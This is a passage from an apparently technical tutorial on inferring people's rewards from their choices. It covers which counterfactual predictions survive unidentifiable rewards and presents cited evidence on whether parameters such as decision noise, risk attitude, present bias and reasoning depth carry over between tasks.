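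A similar error occurs when the observer is wrong about the available options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper product on its merits and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst for their true reward among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers something close to the opposite reward. Other errors do much less harm, so the paper suggests deliberately erring in those directions.

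### Predictions that survive

An observer who can't identify the reward may still be able to predict what would happen if something changed. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied such predictions, which economists call counterfactuals, in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021). Rawat and Rust report their finding that predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend on the assumptions used to choose a reward, but that important classes of them do not.

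The algebra of reward shaping shows which predictions are safe. If the observer knows β, γ and the dynamics and sees one environment, any two rewards that fit are related by

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + h(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

where h can be any function of the state. A prediction is safe if h cancels out of it. That is why the observer can predict the effect of a bonus of known value, even after choosing the wrong anchor.

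The observer can also predict what happens after removing an option, because the remaining options keep their old rewards and dynamics. The harm that the removal does to the person is identifiable too. Suppose someone prevents the person at home from ever leaving. The loss is the same whether the person enjoys setting out, being in the park or walking there. It is 13.1 if the variation in their choices reflects passing tastes, and 7.3 if it reflects mistakes. The observer can calculate both losses without knowing the reward, but has to decide what the variation means to choose between them.

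Predictions fail when a change multiplies an unknown reward. Doubling the reward for leaving home affects someone who enjoys setting out, but not someone who only likes being in the park, because they get no reward for leaving. Similarly, an observer can predict the effect of a fixed fee more safely than the effect of a charge proportional to an unknown benefit. Predictions also usually fail when the dynamics or the discount factor change, unless the new environment meets the condition that Rolland and colleagues give.

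*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI systems whose world models are only partly known. It examines which actions a system might take in new conditions under any of the world models that remain possible, rather than trying to identify the correct one.

All these predictions still depend on the planner. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that the person wants the opposite of their true reward and consistently works against their own wishes. This observer would correctly predict what the person does after losing an option, but would count the loss of 7.3 as a gain of 7.3. Offering a small payment for one of the remaining options would expose the error, since the observer would expect the payment to make the person choose that option less often.

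## Whether biases measured on one task hold on another

Shah and colleagues doubted that people plan the same way on different kinds of task. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving the same people several tasks. Their results look contradictory unless one specifies exactly what has to stay the same from one task to another.

### Form, rank and value

The *form* of a bias carries over if the same formula describes the person on both tasks, possibly with different parameter values. A person's *rank* carries over if the people who make the most mistakes on one task also make the most on the other. The *value* carries over if someone with a β of 0.5 on the button task also has a β of 0.5 on the target task.

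A simple model keeps these claims apart. It splits each person's β on each task into four parts:

log β = μ + person + task + interaction

μ is the average over all people and tasks. The person term is how careful this person generally is, the task term is how careful people generally are on this task, and the interaction is what is specific to this person on this task. The model uses logarithms because the observer divides by β, so halving β doubles the inferred reward gap.

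Suppose Ann's β on the buttons is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.6. If β depends only on the person, each will have the same β on the target task. If everyone's β is halved there, Ann's falls to 0.2 and Ben's to 0.3. Ben is still more careful than Ann, but an observer who used the button estimates would infer reward gaps half as large as the true ones. If the interactions between person and task are large, Ann might have a β of 0.6 on the target task and Ben 0.3. The softmax formula would still describe them both, but an observer who relied on the button estimates would wrongly conclude that Ben is more careful on the target task.

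Calibration requires the value of β to carry over from one task to the other. If only people's ranking by β carries over, that is enough provided the observer also knows the task term, for example from paying other people to do something very like the target task. If only the form of the bias carries over, the observer has to measure β on the target task itself. To work out which of two options a person prefers, the observer only needs β to be positive.

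### How noise lowers a correlation

Studies of transfer usually report the correlation between people's scores on two tasks. Let P be the variance of the person term, I the variance of the interaction, and N the variance of the sampling error in each estimate of log β. If I and N are the same for both tasks, then

correlation = P / (P + I + N)

The task term is missing because the correlation doesn't change when everyone becomes more or less careful by the same proportion. Everyone could be ten times as careful on one task as on the other, and the correlation could still be 1. A high correlation therefore can't show that the value measured on one task holds on the other.

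A low correlation can't show that rank fails to carry over either, because noise also lowers the correlation. The table assumes that people's β varies by about 30% around an average of 0.5, and that the observer estimates β from choices with a gap of 2 tokens.

| Choices per task | Typical error in each person's β | Correlation if β is identical on both tasks | Correlation if the true correlation is 0.5 |
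|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 16% | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.49 |

With 20 choices per task, perfect transfer would produce a measured correlation of 0.26, but with 200, the same measured correlation would imply a true correlation of only about 0.33.

Researchers can remove the effect of noise by giving people each task twice. The correlation between two runs of the same task, called its reliability, is (P + I) / (P + I + N). Dividing the correlation between the tasks by the reliability gives P / (P + I), the correlation they would find with unlimited data. If the tasks differ in reliability, they divide by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Alternatively, they can simulate people whose parameters are identical on both tasks, analyse the simulated choices in the usual way, and see how high the correlation gets.

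### Attitudes to risk

The largest body of evidence concerns risk. A dislike of risk may be part of what a person values or part of how they plan. Either way, an observer who measures it on one task to correct for it on another needs it to hold on both.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Nine came from behavioural tasks, nearly all with real money at stake. In one task, participants pumped up a virtual balloon that could burst. In others, they chose between gambles, some with stated odds and some whose odds they had to discover by sampling. The rest of the measures came from questionnaires about attitudes to risk and actual risky activities, such as smoking and gambling.

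The average correlation between the behavioural measures was just 0.08 after adjustment for age, sex and study centre. The researchers ranked participants on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. These averages were barely more spread out than averages of random ranks would have been. If people had kept the same rank on every measure, the averages would have ranged from close to 1 to close to 1,507.

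Noise probably explains part of the low correlation between tasks. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a correlation of 0.08 would mean a true correlation of 0.16. For people's true ranks to be identical on every task, noise would have to make up 92% of the variation. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* covers 358 measures of risk preference and reports that behavioural measures were considerably less stable over time than self-reports. But people's attitudes can change between sessions, so this instability isn't purely noise.

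The scores may also understate how much carries over, because simple measures such as the number of pumps or the share of risky gambles chosen mix a person's attitude to risk with their β. Someone who chooses at random takes the risky gamble half the time, whatever they think of risk. They would look cautious on a task where most people take the gamble and daring on one where most people refuse it. A fitted model that separates risk attitude from β might find more consistency. These results are therefore strong evidence against carrying a raw score from one task to another, but weaker evidence against carrying over a well-estimated parameter.

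People's descriptions of themselves were more consistent. The attitude questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another and 0.13 with the measures of actual risky activities, compared with only 0.03 between the behavioural tasks and those activities. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor of risk preference, which came mainly from the questionnaires. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* gives a correlation of 0.85 between this factor's values in 109 people who took the measures twice, six months apart.

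So an observer who wants to know whether one person takes more risks than another may do better to ask them than to watch them gamble in a laboratory. However, some of the consistency in people's answers may reflect a stable self-image. A questionnaire score could help predict how people rank, but it does not measure how many tokens a person would give up to avoid a gamble, which is the value that calibration needs.

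### Learning from rewards

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested parameters from fitted models, including β. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, people learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred, and the right answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes held a gold coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the memory task, people learned which of three buttons went with each picture, in sets of two to five pictures, and every right answer earned a reward.

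The researchers fitted the model that best described behaviour on each task. A learning rate is the fraction by which a person moves their estimate of an option's value towards the latest result. The table gives the average parameter values.

| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | Not comparable |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
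| Learning rate after no reward | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | Not in the model | 0.19 |

The parameter values clearly did not carry over, since they differed more between tasks than between people on the same task. Suppose one of these people chooses A over B 82% of the time on a target task, which gives log-odds of 1.5. An observer who uses the decision noise from the box task would infer that A is worth 0.5 rewards more than B to that person. With the noise from the butterfly task, the observer would infer a gap of 0.14 rewards. These answers differ by a factor of 3.5, even though both noise measurements came from the same person on the same day.

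Some of the difference probably reflects exploration rather than error. When boxes can swap without warning, it makes sense to check the other box now and then, and the model counts those checks as noise. An observer who took them for mistakes would set β too low for a task that gives no reason to explore, and so would overestimate the differences between the person's rewards. The learning rates also mean different things in different models. The model for the memory task includes a separate working memory that does part of the learning, which may help explain why its learning rates are so low.

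People's rank order on a parameter partly carried over from one task to another. Eckstein and colleagues predicted each person's parameter on one task from the same parameter on another, controlling for age. The resulting coefficients can be read much like correlations.

| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and memory | Boxes and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
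| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

The butterfly task was more similar to each of the other two tasks than they were to each other. For noise and learning from rewards, only the links with the butterfly task were statistically significant. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

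To separate low transfer from noisy estimates, the researchers simulated people who used identical parameters on every task and analysed their choices in the same way. Real people's correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones in all but two cases, so noise cannot explain all of the gap. One exception was the learning rate after a reward on the butterfly and box tasks, which had a coefficient of only 0.13 but a correlation not significantly below what perfect transfer would produce. Decision noise on those two tasks had a higher coefficient, 0.28, but its correlation was significantly below that ceiling. Without the simulation, decision noise would have appeared to carry over better than the learning rate.

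Decision noise fell with age on all three tasks, and people with more of it did worse on all three, so it probably reflects how careful a person is in general. The learning rate after no reward rose with age on the memory task, where a missing reward always meant a wrong answer. But on the box task, where the right box was empty a quarter of the time, it fell through childhood and was lowest at about 13 to 15. People seem to adjust this learning rate to the task, so an observer should not treat it as a fixed property of the person.

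Other researchers rely on such parameters carrying over between tasks even when their data suggest otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* combined studies of patients by assuming that a model of behaviour on one task could simulate behaviour on another. Every parameter's value varied consistently with the study it came from, and the paper says the assumption is unlikely to hold in any straightforward way.

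### Impatience about work and about money

Present bias measured with money may not match present bias measured with work, even though the same person faces a conflict between now and later in many parts of life. Economists used to measure it mostly with payments, such as a choice between 100 now and 110 tomorrow. In a 2015 experiment, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people to spread both work and payments over time. They estimated a present-bias factor κ of 0.89 for work and 0.99 for money, where 1 means no present bias. Only the estimate for work differed significantly from 1.

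One reason for the difference is that people can save or borrow money but cannot store up an hour of dull typing. They need not spend a payment on the day they receive it, so an observer who offers a choice between earlier and later payments may not be controlling when they enjoy the money. In that case, the known reward, money, differs somewhat from the pleasure the observer meant to offer.

*Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separated present bias over effort from present bias over money in one three-day experiment. Participants chose how many strings of characters to type, at various rates of pay, on the same day or on a later one. All pay arrived on the evening of the third day. Comparing choices about work for the same day with choices about work for a later day gave κ for effort. Comparing choices made on the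 third day, when pay was almost immediate, with earlier choices gave κ for money.

Different versions of the analysis of 80 people gave estimates of κ from 0.70 to 0.79 for effort and from 0.93 to 1.09 for money. The estimate for money was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.26 in one version, but a model with separate parameters for effort and money fitted significantly better than one with shared parameters. The sums were small, averaging about 35 pence a day for the typing, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone tempted by a large payment.

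When the researchers forced κ to be the same for both tasks, they estimated it at 0.71, close to the figure for effort. Suppose an observer applied that estimate to a person who takes £8 now over £10 next week. With a κ of 0.71, the later payment is worth only £7.10 to them today, so present bias explains the choice. With a κ of 0.95, it is worth £9.50, which is more than £8, so the observer should look for another explanation, such as a bill due this week.

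People's ranks seemed to carry over much better than the values. The rank correlation between a person's κ for effort and their κ for money was 0.77. But the design probably inflates this correlation, because the amount of same-day work a person chose on the second day enters both estimates. Someone who happened to be busy that day would look impatient about effort, because they put off work until the third day, and impatient about money, because they worked less than on the day the money arrived. Estimating the two factors from separate sets of choices would remove this shared error.

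People's foresight about their own impatience carried over between tasks less well than the impatience itself. The researchers asked people to predict their own later choices and used the predictions to estimate how much present bias each person expected to have. The rank correlation between the bias people expected with effort and with money was 0.30. So an observer can't assume that someone who foresees their own impatience with money will also see the value of a deadline for their coursework.

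### Reasoning about other people

Planning depth is another bias an observer might hope to measure on one task and reuse on others. In games, economists often describe a similar limit with *level-k* models. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds best to level-1 players, and so on. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average pick. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

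Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, estimated the same people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between the two sets of levels. People with higher levels than others in one family were no more likely to have higher levels in the other. Direct tests of strategic reasoning generally did not predict people's levels either.

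Georganas and colleagues found that people's reasoning levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games but had virtually no correlation from game to game within the other. So even tasks that a researcher groups together may not share a parameter. A player's level also depends on their beliefs about the opponents. Someone who can reason three steps ahead may stop at one because they expect the others to stop there, and that expectation can change from game to game. Planning depth in a maze doesn't depend on beliefs about opponents, so it may carry over better than these results suggest, though the earlier evidence from chess players makes it doubtful that depth is independent of experience.

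### Testing whole models on new gambles

The form of a bias has held up better across tasks. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) used data from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. Each person had stated what guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a gamble. The researchers fitted a model to one group's answers and used it to predict another's.

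One of the models was cumulative prospect theory, which assumes that people distort probabilities. In the version they used, a probability p gets the weight

w(p) = d pᶜ / (d pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)

where c sets how strongly people distort probabilities and d sets how attractive they find gambles overall. With d = 1 and c = 0.6, a 10% chance counts as 21% and a 90% chance as 79%. Two more parameters describe how much people value larger gains and losses. The main rival was a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and assumes nothing in particular about how people choose.

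When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same group, prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's. For transfer to a new group, they divided each method's error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted directly to that group. Both methods could transfer almost perfectly, but the forest's worst failures were much larger. The ratio ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th for prospect theory, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest.

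The failures came mainly from new gambles rather than new people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had seen the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well. They also found that tuning the flexible methods to predict better within one group made them transfer worse than they did with default settings.

An observer who wants to infer rewards is by definition working on a new kind of question, so the comparison favours a planner with a few meaningful parameters over one that learns everything from known-reward tasks. Shah and colleagues tested their network on the same kind of grid it had trained on, where flexible methods do best. But even prospect theory sometimes had more than twice the lowest achievable error. These data also compare groups of people, not the same person on two tasks, so they support carrying over the form of a bias and a rough average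 for its strength, but not an individual's parameters.

### Holding out a known-reward task

Since transfer varies so much, an observer should test it for the tasks at hand. They can choose several known-reward tasks that resemble the target task and vary in the ways it might differ from them, such as difficulty, stakes and time pressure. They then fit the bias on all but one of these tasks, predict the person's choices on the remaining one, and compare the prediction with the actual choices. Repeating this with each task left out in turn shows how far they can trust the estimate on a new task.

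The observer should also infer the reward on the held-out task as if it were unknown. A method can predict choices fairly well and still get the rewards badly wrong, as joint training did in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

Suppose the target is a choice between two flats, and one person does five known-reward tasks with 200 choices each. In every choice, the better option pays 2 tokens more. The payments are easy to see in the button and price-label tasks, while the other three require comparing routes on a map, phone tariffs or the totals of two shopping lists. Each prediction in the table uses the geometric mean of β on the other four tasks.

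| Held-out task | Chose the better option | β per token | Predicted share | Inferred gap (true gap 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price labels | 80% | 0.69 | 67% | 4.0 |
| Buttons | 73% | 0.50 | 68% | 2.6 |
| Routes on a map | 69% | 0.40 | 69% | 2.0 |
| Phone tariffs | 65% | 0.31 | 70% | 1.4 |
| Shopping lists | 62% | 0.24 | 71% | 1.1 |

Sampling error in a share based on 200 choices is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't easily explain misses of 13 points for the price labels and 9 for the shopping lists. Misses of this size might be tolerable for predicting choices alone, but the inferred gap is twice the true gap for the price labels and about half the true gap for the shopping lists.

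### Widening the range for β

The observer can use this variation to make a more realistic estimate for the flats, where the person chooses A 82% of the time. The average of log β over the five tasks is −0.91, which corresponds to a β of 0.40. The variance of the five values is 0.164, but sampling error would produce about 0.045 even if β were the same on every task. That leaves about 0.119 for real variation between tasks. With only one person, the observer can't tell how much of this comes from the task term and how much from the interaction.

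For a new task, the observer adds the uncertainty in the average, which is 0.164/5 = 0.033. The total variance is then 0.152, so the standard deviation is 0.39. Two standard deviations on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 2.2, so β on the new task could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.88. Dividing log-odds of 1.5 by these values gives the range for the gap.

| What the observer assumes about β | Best estimate of the gap | Plausible range |
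|---|---|---|
| The same as on the buttons | 3.0 tokens | 2.3 to 4.4 |
| Varies between tasks as it did across these five | 3.7 tokens | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| The same variation, allowing for how poorly five tasks measure it | 3.7 tokens | 1.3 to 11 |

The ranges leave out the sampling error in the 82%. Including it would widen them slightly. The last row uses 2.8 standard deviations instead of two, which is the usual adjustment when the spread is estimated from five values.

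The wider range can change what an assistant should do. Suppose flat A costs the person an extra 5 tokens. An observer who relied on the buttons alone would be confident that A isn't worth it. With the wider range, the chance that A is worth it is about one in four, so the assistant has good reason to ask before ruling it out. Under every range, the person prefers A when the two flats cost the same, because β was positive on every task.

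More data on the known-reward tasks would help little. Even if the observer knew the average and the spread exactly, β would still vary between tasks by a factor of 2 in either direction. The observer could narrow the range by finding out what makes β vary. In this example, β is lowest on the two tasks that call for arithmetic. If choosing a flat also calls for arithmetic, a β of about 0.28 may be more suitable, which gives a gap of 5.5 tokens. But some pattern is easy to find in five tasks, so the observer should check this one on a sixth before using it.

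Measuring β on the target task itself is better still. The observer could add 1 token to flat B and see how often the person chooses A. That share should fall from 82% to 73% if β is 0.5, but only to 78% if β is 0.25. This works only if the token's value adds to the value the person already places on the flat. If nobody can add a payment to the target task, the observer has to rely on the wide range.

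Data from other people can help identify the task term. If a large group did all five tasks and nearly everyone was about half as careful with tariffs as with buttons, the observer could apply that ratio to someone who has only pressed buttons. This approach would work for decision noise if the modest correlations Eckstein and colleagues found are mainly due to measurement error. It would fail for levels of reasoning in games, where a person's result in one family of games did not help predict their result in another.

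### Targets unlike any known-reward task

The calculation for the flats assumes that log β follows a bell curve. Andrews and colleagues show how to forecast without assuming a particular shape, by treating the known tasks and the new one as random draws from the same collection. They mostly forecast prediction errors, but note that their method also works for parameters. In the simplest case, with n known tasks, β on the next one falls between the lowest and highest known values with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely to have the lowest value or the highest. For the five tasks above, there is a two-in-three chance that β lies between 0.24 and 0.69, which puts the gap between 2.2 and 6.1 tokens. Raising the chance to 95% would take 39 tasks.

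This guarantee holds only if the target is typical of the collection. Researchers tend to pick tasks that are short, easy to explain and cheap to run, so the known tasks may resemble one another more than any of them resembles the target, which would make the observed spread in β too small.

Andrews and colleagues extend their method to a target drawn from a different collection. They assume that each kind of data is between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely in the target's collection as in the known one. With their 44 groups, the guaranteed chance that a forecast holds is 81% when Γ is 1, 70% when Γ is 2 and 54% when Γ is 3. When Γ is above 1, the observer also has to widen the forecast because they don't know which kinds are more likely. If the target is a kind that never appears among the known tasks, no value of Γ is large enough and the method gives no guarantee.

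In every known-reward task, somebody set the reward or could at least be confident of what it was. Nobody can do that for decisions about careers, friendships or where to live, which is partly why those decisions matter to an observer. People may make them more carefully because so much is at stake, or less carefully because they get little practice and slow feedback. Testing on a held-out known-reward task can't measure this difference, because that task has a known reward too.

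The observer then has to use judgement to decide how much to widen the range. Doubling the standard deviation of log β in the example would widen the range for the gap to between 0.8 and 18 tokens. At that width, the button presses and shopping lists add almost nothing to the estimate beyond the assumption that the person usually chooses what they prefer.
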